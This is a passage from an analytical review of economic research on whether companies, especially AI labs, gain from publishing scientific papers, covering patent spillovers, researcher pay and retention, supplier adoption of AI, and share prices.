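The share of company papers matters less than Jee and Sohn suggest. They warn that a pool full of company papers helps rivals as much as the firm, so the firm needs complementary assets to benefit more than they do. The evidence for this advice is weak, though the advice may still be good. When they included all three features together, the estimate for this share was no longer distinguishable from zero for the firm, and was barely distinguishable from zero for outsiders.

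### Outsiders gain more patents

Jee and Sohn conclude that the firm gains more than outsiders do when its pool grows. This is true in percentage terms, but the firm starts from a very low base. The publishing firms account for 146 patent applications in the data and outsiders for 5,533, 38 times as many. (One passage gives 5,333, but only 5,533 fits the study's total of 11,368 records.) An application that cites papers from several pools can be counted more than once.

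The table shows what the percentages mean for 1,000 company papers with the average number of applications.

| | Publishing firms | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per 1,000 papers | 25 | 948 |
| With ten more papers in each pool | 31 | 1,015 |
| Increase | 6 | 67 |

Outsiders therefore gain about ten patent applications for each one the firm gains, or about 17 when similarity rises by 0.1. These figures are rough because they apply the estimated percentages to simple averages, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

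A firm could in principle catch up, because its rate rises faster. In the full regression, with similarity and the company share at their averages, the two rates are equal at about 170 papers. The average pool in the data has 11 papers and the largest has 301, so very few company papers reach that number.

Still, outsiders are a large group that includes universities and companies in unrelated industries. A single competitor would need to have filed about 2.6% of the outsiders' applications to match the publishing firms' 146. Jee and Sohn don't say who the outsiders were, so a firm could have gained more than any one of its rivals even though outsiders as a group filed far more applications.

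A firm's own patents can also make up for a larger number of patents by rivals. Arora and colleagues estimated that, for American manufacturers, six citations from a firm's own patents make up for ten from rivals' patents. If the same rate applied here, the 146 applications would make up for about 240 by rivals, or 4% of the outsiders' total. Large technology companies hold many of the patents in AI, so rivals could easily have filed more than that. But the rate comes from direct citations in other industries and may be quite different for AI.

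Both counts are probably too low. The papers had at most 11 years to lead to a patent, and the patent data are from January 2018, when many applications from the previous 18 months were still secret. The pools also include only papers from the 20 conferences and journals, so they leave out, for example, a medical paper that used a company's method to read scans.

### Whether the outside work causes the patents

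A good paper attracts more citations, and the firm that wrote it is also more likely to keep working on the subject and patent the results. Citations and patents could therefore rise together even if the firm never used the outside work. Jee and Sohn adjusted for the authors' publication records and the number of earlier patents linked to the pool, but they acknowledge that they couldn't measure the paper's quality.

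The firm's stronger percentages may have another explanation. Jee and Sohn describe the pool as other people's work but don't mention removing the firm's own later papers from it. If a company published a paper, followed it with a second one and patented the result, this would look like spill-in even though no outsider had contributed. A company's follow-up papers also tend to resemble the original, which might be why similarity matters more for the firm.

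Some of the patents may also have succeeded despite the pool, since about 19% of the patent citations are to papers that cast doubt on whether the invention was new.

Shvadron got closer to cause and effect by using the fact that some papers got more readers than others by chance. Until the early 2000s, many researchers kept up with their field by leafing through printed journals in libraries. Journal staff generally filled each issue with papers in the order they had accepted them, so it was mostly luck whether a company's paper appeared in the same issue as one by a famous scientist. Researchers who picked up the issue for the famous scientist might also notice the company's paper and build on it.

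Shvadron measured fame by H-index, the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. An author whose papers have ten, six, three and one citations has an H-index of 3. For each company paper, he added up the H-indexes of the two most prominent other authors in the same journal issue. He compared papers only within the same journal and year, since famous scientists tend to choose better journals.

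The calculation has two steps. Leaving out the adjustments for the firm, the journal and the authors' own fame, they are

ln(follow-on research) = α × ln(fame of the other authors)

chance of a later patent = β × predicted ln(follow-on research).

The predicted amount in the second line depends only on the luck of the issue, so the paper's quality shouldn't affect it. Economists call this kind of luck an instrumental variable. Follow-on research here means all outside papers within three steps of the original.

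The main sample has 164,516 observations from 1,522 listed American firms and covers journal articles from 1990 to 2012, with a paper by two firms counted twice. When the fame of the other authors in the same journal issue doubled, follow-on research rose by about 7%. As a check, Shvadron replaced those authors with famous ones from a different issue of the same journal in the same year. These authors made no clear difference, as one would expect if readers had to pick up the issue itself.

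Shvadron found that doubling the follow-on research raises the chance that the paper's company authors will file a patent for the firm five or more years later from about 30% to 37%. When he counted patents from three years on, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, in his *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms’ Interactions with Academia* (2024), also found that the chance of a patent at least ten years later rises from about 14% to 21%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from one to 12 percentage points. A late gain makes sense, since outsiders need time to do the research and the firm needs time to use it.

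### How much weight the 37% can bear

The luck of which journal issue a paper appeared in never came close to doubling its follow-on research. A paper whose neighbours had a combined H-index of 114 (the 75th percentile) would get about 8% more follow-on research than one whose neighbours had 50 (the 25th percentile), and its authors' chance of a later patent would be less than one percentage point higher. The estimated increase from 30% to 37% relies on the same pattern continuing far beyond the differences that luck produced.

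The estimates are also surprisingly large. In the 2024 version, for patents filed at least ten years later, the method based on journal issues gives an increase of 6.6 percentage points when follow-on research doubles, while simply comparing papers that have more follow-on research with papers that have less gives 0.2. The simple comparison should exaggerate the benefit, because good papers attract more follow-on research and also lead to more patents.

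Shvadron suggests that chance readers were more likely to come from other fields and find unexpected uses for the work. In the 2024 version, Shvadron suggested instead that citations from chance readers were less likely to come from work that seriously extended the research, and mainly showed the firm that others valued it. The numbers fit both explanations, so they can't show what the outside readers contributed.

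Attention might also have helped the authors in ways unrelated to follow-on research. A researcher whose paper appeared in a widely read issue might have received more invitations, or met someone who later helped with an invention. The method would attribute these benefits to the papers that cited the work.

The study also measures only whether the authors filed at least one patent, not how many patents the firm got. Shvadron estimated the effect on the number of patents by a similar method, and the result was positive but not statistically significant. He also found that researchers tend to stay longer at the firm when outsiders build on their work, which gives them more time to file patents there. If they had left, the firm might have hired replacements who patented just as much. There is therefore good evidence that outside interest makes a paper's authors more likely to patent again for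 the firm, but weaker evidence that the firm ends up with more patents.

### Useful findings or a vote of confidence

A firm might patent more after outsiders build on its papers because it uses what they discovered, or because managers see their interest and decide the research deserves more funding. To separate these explanations, Shvadron divided the patents filed at least five years later by whether they cited the follow-on research. When the amount of follow-on research doubles, the chance of a patent that cites it rises from about 4% to 8%, and the chance of one that doesn't rises from about 30% to 36%.

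Most of the additional patents therefore seem not to cite the outside work. The increase in patents that do cite it is also partly automatic, because inventors have more papers to cite.

Shvadron interprets the patents without citations as a sign that outside interest gives managers more confidence in a project, which may lead them to put more money into it. Consistent with this, the effect on these patents was larger when the paper's authors were less well known and managers had less information for judging the project. But inventors often fail to cite research they relied on, so some of these patents may have used outsiders' findings.

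This difference affects whether a firm needs to publish. A firm that wants outsiders to improve its method has to let many people see it, because it can't know who will have the useful idea. A firm that mostly wants an independent opinion of its researchers could pay a few experts to review the work in confidence, without showing the method to rivals.

### When the firm gains more

Shvadron also compared different kinds of papers. For each kind, the table shows how many percentage points a doubling of follow-on research adds to the chance of a patent at least three years later.

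| What differs | Smaller increase | Larger increase |
|---|---|---|
| Patent on the same work | No matching patent: 5.2 | Matching patent: 6.9 |
| Who wrote the paper | Company and university researchers: 3.6 | Company researchers only: 5.0 |
| How new the subject is | Well explored: 4.0 | Little explored: 5.5 |
| Government funding for the subject | Less: 4.2 | More: 5.9 |

All of these increases are uncertain because the overall estimate for patents after three years isn't statistically significant. The differences between the columns are statistically clearer, except the one for government funding, but Shvadron doesn't claim they are causal.

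Outside work probably leads to more patents for the firm when the firm has also patented the invention in its paper, because it controls the original invention and can develop outsiders' improvements more safely. In a new subject, a company's paper can draw in people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on it, whereas a crowded subject will advance with or without the paper. Government funding may also help because it tends to keep the resulting research open for companies to use.

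A firm that did the research itself has staff who understand it well enough to use outside work that builds on it. If the expertise belonged to a university partner, the firm may lose much of it when the project ends. This could be a drawback for AI companies, which now publish far more papers with academics than alone. However, some of their joint papers rely heavily on the company's own researchers, and Shvadron does not separate these from other joint papers in the comparison.

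In the 2024 version, Shvadron also reports that technological leaders benefit more than firms with close competitors. This finding is encouraging for the largest AI companies in some of their older businesses, but less so in language models, where several labs are only months apart.

### When others patent the results

If outsiders can also patent inventions based on the research that follows from a firm's papers, they may leave less for the firm to patent. Shvadron looked for signs of this by following firms from year to year between 1980 and 2015. When twice as many outsiders' patents cited this follow-on research, the firm filed about 5% fewer patents the next year and published about 9% fewer papers. When twice as many of the firm's own patents cited it, the firm filed about 10% more patents.

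The amount of follow-on research was no longer clearly linked to the firm's patenting once he included both kinds of patents. This suggests that a firm gains little from a large body of follow-on research unless it turns some of that research into its own inventions.

These figures are only correlations. A firm that filed many patents last year will usually file many this year, which alone would produce much of the 10%. The 5% could mean that outsiders had taken the best opportunities, or that the firm was already losing interest in a field that others were entering.

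Follow-on research can help outsiders as well as the firm that published the paper. In the 2024 version, Shvadron found that papers with more follow-on research also received more citations from outsiders' patents. He couldn't use the accident of which journal issue a paper appeared in to test whether the research caused those citations, because a reader who noticed the paper in the library might have used it in an invention without any follow-on research. Papers in the main sample of the 2025 study received an average of 0.3 citations from the publishing firm's own patents and 2.3 from outsiders' patents.

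### How far the results apply to AI

Shvadron's evidence on cause and effect comes mostly from other industries. More than half of the papers in his main sample come from chemical and drug companies, and about 9% come from business services, the category that includes many software companies. In a simple comparison, follow-on research was more strongly linked to patents for these service companies than for chemical or electronics firms, but they had too few papers for the method based on journal issues.

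The main sample also leaves out conference papers, the usual way to publish in AI, because conferences don't assign papers to issues by order of acceptance. Shvadron analysed about 24,600 of them separately. Authors whose papers had twice as much follow-on research filed about 3% more patents afterwards. But this is another simple comparison, and better papers could lead to both more follow-on research and more patents.

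Even for journals, the method depends on people reading print. The fame of the neighbouring authors mattered most in the 1990s and less after researchers moved online. AI researchers find most papers through searches, social media and recommendations, which bring far more readers to papers that already look important. An economist could look for a similar accident in AI, such as a paper's place in a long daily list of new preprints. But that place wouldn't be pure luck either, because researchers who know that the top of the list gets more readers can time their submissions.

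Jee and Sohn studied AI papers, including conference papers, but only from 2006 to 2016, when the leading labs published more freely. Outsiders may find less to extend in the labs' current papers. In an earlier study of major AI conferences and journals, Jee and Sohn found that papers with company authors shaped the direction of later research more than other papers did.

The delays of eight years or more are another problem, because a new AI method may be out of date long before then. AI researchers build on each other's work much faster than chemists do, so useful results probably return to the firm sooner, but neither study measured how much sooner.

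Patent counts also leave out gains that come through products, such as Google's from BERT and OpenAI's from the transformer.

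## Effects on staff, suppliers and investors

A company may publish to attract researchers, persuade suppliers to invest or impress shareholders, and it can do all three without filing a patent. Economists have looked for these gains in wages, employment records and share prices. The main difficulty is attributing the gains to publishing, because companies that publish a lot also tend to be good at research and might have done well anyway.

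### What researchers give up to publish

Comparing average salaries at open and secretive companies can hide how much pay scientists give up to be able to publish. In an invented example, Ana gets two offers of $120,000 from companies that would let her publish and one of $135,000 from a company that wouldn't. Ben gets one offer of $80,000 with publishing and two of $90,000 without. Ana would have to give up $15,000 to publish, and Ben $10,000. Yet the offers with publishing average about $107,000 and the others $105,000, because the open companies made more of their offers to Ana, the more sought-after scientist.

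Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the offers each person received. Many of the postdoctoral biologists in the sample had several offers before they accepted a job. The more scientific jobs paid less, even among offers from employers other than universities. This result depended on comparing offers to the same person.

The method controls for differences in the scientists' ability but not for differences between the employers. A company that encourages publishing may also have better colleagues or more interesting projects, and a biologist might take a pay cut for those.

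*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed over 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to enter the job market. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society asked for more money to stop publishing, while people who cared more about pay asked for less.

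Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* describes a related survey in which 1,400 young life scientists named the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. This isolates the value they place on publishing better than real job offers do, though people may not act on their survey answers.

In the bargaining model described earlier, the firm deals with one scientist who values publishing at a fixed amount. The surveys suggest that this amount is zero for many people and very large for a few, so a secretive company could hire people who don't mind and pay nothing extra. However, candidates from top universities and those who rated their own ability highly asked for the most money to give up publishing, so a company that hires only people who don't mind may end up with weaker researchers.

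The best researchers are still expensive to hire when a company lets them publish. In the 2014 survey, the candidates who wanted the most extra pay to give up publishing also expected higher salaries than other candidates when they could publish. Suppose a top candidate would accept $150,000 with publishing and $190,000 without, while an average candidate would accept $110,000 either way. Allowing publication saves the company $40,000 on the top candidate, who still costs $40,000 more than the average one.

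None of this evidence comes from AI labs, and all of it is more than ten years old. A discount of a few thousand dollars would hardly matter to a lab now, but the link between ability and wanting to publish could matter a lot.

### Papers also advertise the people who wrote them

Competitors can see from a paper who did the work and how good it is. *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value* (Simeth and Cincera, 2015) lists this among the costs of publishing, because researchers with more outside options may need better pay to stay. Sauermann and Roach add that the effect depends on why a scientist publishes. One who accepts lower pay out of belief in open science may be content for years, but one who is building a reputation may later ask for a rise or leave.

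Suppose a lab saves $20,000 a year on each of 100 researchers by letting them publish, for a total of $2 million. If the papers lead two more people to leave each year, and each costs $1 million to replace, the lab saves nothing overall. But Shvadron finds that researchers stay longer when outsiders build on their work, which suggests that recognition can also help a firm keep people. Publishing could therefore raise or lower turnover.

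Google DeepMind's recent departures are the nearest thing to a test, at an AI lab, of how publication limits affect hiring and retention. Fortune (2026) reported that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The data came from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work. Zeki noted that DeepMind had become worse at keeping and attracting talent at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and suggested that the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research.

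The timing fits, but there are several other explanations. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) reports that some employees publicly said they had resigned over Google's April 2026 deal to let the Pentagon use its technology, and that anonymous sources said the deal often came up in exit interviews. Competitors were also bidding hard for well-known people. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid heavily to bring back, had left again, this time for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic.

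DeepMind's noncompete clauses make it harder to infer why staff left from when they joined a competitor. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some staff out of the industry for up to a year after they left. Someone who quit over the publication rules in spring 2025 might not have started at a competitor until spring 2026, when the Pentagon deal was in the news.

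The destinations don't suggest that most of these people wanted a more open employer, since 39% went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which reveal little about how they build their models. But a safety researcher could still move to Anthropic to publish, and Carlini went there partly because of his difficulties with DeepMind's approval process. DeepMind probably lost some researchers because of the rules, but nobody has shown that the rules caused many of the departures. A better test would compare departures among staff working on generative AI, whose papers the reported embargo covered, with departures among DeepMind staff in other fields, before and after the change.

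### Whether papers help suppliers adopt AI

A company may also publish to influence its suppliers. Suppose a manufacturer wants its suppliers to use AI to check the quality of their parts. Each supplier would have to hire specialists and build a system compatible with the manufacturer's, and it would lose most of what it spent if the manufacturer dropped the plan or changed suppliers. If every supplier holds back because of that risk, the plan fails, even though all of them would have gained from it.

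Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) argue in *Publishing to Coordinate* that scientific papers can help a company coordinate its suppliers. A paper gives suppliers technical details they can use freely and shows that the company is serious about AI. Because it is public, each supplier also knows that the others can see it. A private conversation can't do that, and a patent might make suppliers worry about paying for a licence. Some AI companies do address suppliers in their papers. For example, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model includes suggestions to chip makers about future hardware.

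To test the idea, Jiao and colleagues used 43,137 yearly records of listed American firms from 2014 to 2019. The firms' AI papers rose from 2,592 in the first year to 6,609 in the last. (The study's introduction says that AI went from 11% to 29% of all corporate scientific output, but those figures are each year's share of the AI papers in the sample.) They measured a supplier's use of AI by the number of its employees with AI skills, and estimated

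suppliers' AI staff next year = β × firm's AI papers this year + controls + firm effect + year effect.

The firm effect removes anything about a company that stays the same, such as a long-standing strength in research. The year effect removes changes that affect every company, such as general excitement about AI. The controls include the firm's size, research spending and number of suppliers, and the AI staff that it and its suppliers already had.

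An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's AI papers was associated with 7.1% more AI staff at its suppliers the next year. For a firm that already published 20 papers a year, that increase would be about nine more papers. Without adjusting for other differences between firms, the figure is about 20%, so those differences account for much of the unadjusted figure.

Jiao and colleagues repeated the test for other companies connected to the firm. The table converts their estimates to percentages in the same way. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero.

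| Connected companies | Change in AI staff | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | +7.1% | 1% |
| Business partners | +3.5% | 18% |
| Customers | −2.6% | 22% |
| Competitors | −0.2% | 92% |

They take this as a sign that firms choose to publish research that helps suppliers but not competitors. The result for competitors would be good news for a publishing firm, but a competitor can use a paper without hiring anyone. The partners' estimate is also too uncertain to show that suppliers respond more than partners do.

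Other tests give similarly partial support. The link was about five times as strong in industries where firms and suppliers had short relationships, as expected if papers replace trust built up over time. It was also stronger where firms had more suppliers, longer supply chains or suppliers from more industries. But none of these four differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. When Jiao and colleagues included AI patents alongside papers, only the estimate for papers was significant, but the estimate for patents was more than half as large.

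The sample provides much less evidence than its size suggests. A firm published an AI paper in only 2.1% of the records (about 900), and in at least three quarters of all records the firm has no listed supplier. The result therefore depends on a small group of large publishers.

This design separates the effect of publishing from the effect of being a strong research firm better than most designs do, but only if the firm's research strength stays constant over time. A company that begins a big AI programme will probably publish more, talk to its suppliers more and start buying from firms that already know AI. That change of suppliers would raise their average AI staffing even if no supplier had hired anyone. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every such explanation without a natural experiment.

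Jiao and colleagues also tried to show that the publishing firm benefits. Firms whose suppliers had more AI staff had higher sales, and after accounting for those suppliers, the remaining link between papers and sales wasn't statistically significant. They call this full mediation, meaning that papers raise sales entirely through suppliers. But they estimate that suppliers account for only 7.1% of the link. The other 93% is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

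### What investors pay for

Share prices could in principle capture everything at once, including better staff, better suppliers and the harm from helping competitors. Simeth and Cincera studied 1,739 listed American high-technology firms from 1996 to 2006. They used Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets, and estimated

ln *Q* = ln *q* + ln(1 + γ₁ × R&D/assets + γ₂ × patents/R&D + γ₃ × papers/R&D).

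*q* accounts for how investors valued firms in general in that industry and year, and each γ measures how much they paid for one kind of knowledge. Research and development (R&D) spending, patents and papers are running totals in which older items lose 15% of their weight each year.

One more paper per million dollars of R&D was associated with a 10% higher *Q*, about the same as for one more patent (9%). Adding that many papers would be a large change for most firms and impossible for a leading AI lab, because a lab with $10 billion in cumulative R&D would need another 10,000 papers.

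The quality of the papers seemed to matter more than their number. A firm with all its papers in the top tenth of journals had a *Q* about 12% higher than a firm with none. The link between *Q* and the number of papers became weak once the calculation included journal quality. Simeth and Cincera think the benefit comes from better access to academics and graduates, since a firm publishing only to block patents wouldn't need a prestigious journal.

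However, better journals also publish better research, and investors may have been paying for the research rather than its publication. Simeth and Cincera tried to separate the two by adjusting for how much science a firm used, measured by the share of its patents that cited scientific literature. This adjustment is weak because many patents for inventions that rely on science cite no papers. Simeth and Cincera accept that some of the result may reflect productive research rather than the decision to publish it.

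Publishing a paper can also raise a company's share price by making investors aware of research that would have made money anyway. The higher price helps a company that is about to sell shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026, but it doesn't make the research more profitable.

The results also varied by industry. Makers of scientific and medical instruments were worth more if they published more. For drug and biotechnology firms, only papers in top journals were clearly linked to higher value, and chemical firms showed no gain. In information and communication technology, the group closest to AI, the estimated link between papers and firm value was negative but not statistically significant, although firms with more science-based patents were worth more.

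Simeth and Cincera conclude that in information technology, the harm from helping competitors outweighs the benefits of publishing. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are consistent with a small gain or no effect as well as a loss. The information technology firms studied also included many makers of hardware such as semiconductors, and the study period covers the dot-com boom and crash. Still, the result gives an AI company a reason not to assume that the average gain across all industries applies to it.

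Two other studies found that investors value corporate papers. *Rich on Paper* links academic publications to higher market value among Chinese firms, partly through better staff. The link is stronger for papers in English-language journals than for those in Chinese ones. Jiao and colleagues found that firms with more AI papers relative to their assets had higher stock returns over the following year, and they interpret this as a sign that investors are slow to notice the benefits. They adjusted for size, past returns, profitability and research spending but not for industry. More than half of the AI papers in their main sample came from service companies, a category that includes software, so the higher returns may partly reflect a rise in technology shares generally.

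### AI papers and performance in medical devices

In *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026) followed companies from research to approved products. American regulators must clear a medical device before it goes on sale, and these clearances provide a dated record of which firms brought AI devices to market. The main data contain 9,322 yearly records from 2012 onwards.

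One study measured collaboration by the average number of outside institutions on a firm's AI papers. With one more institution, the chance of introducing an AI device rose by 4.7 percentage points at firms with up to 500 employees and by 2.8 points at larger ones. At the smaller firms, each percentage point increase in that chance raised the value produced per employee by 0.8% to 1.0%. These estimates suggest that one more outside institution raises a small firm's productivity by about 4%. The effect on profit margins was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

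Shermatov and colleagues didn't test whether publishing AI research benefits a firm. They used the number of AI papers only to predict collaboration, and assumed that papers affect a firm's devices and performance in no other way. Simeth and Cincera suggest otherwise for this industry, where doctors influence what hospitals buy. A manufacturer that publishes may win doctors' trust, and its papers would then raise sales directly.

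The assumption also failed a statistical check for all firms together, though it passed for small and large firms separately. A firm with no AI papers in a given year automatically gets a collaboration score of zero, so papers would predict collaboration in these data even if publishing never brought a firm a new partner.
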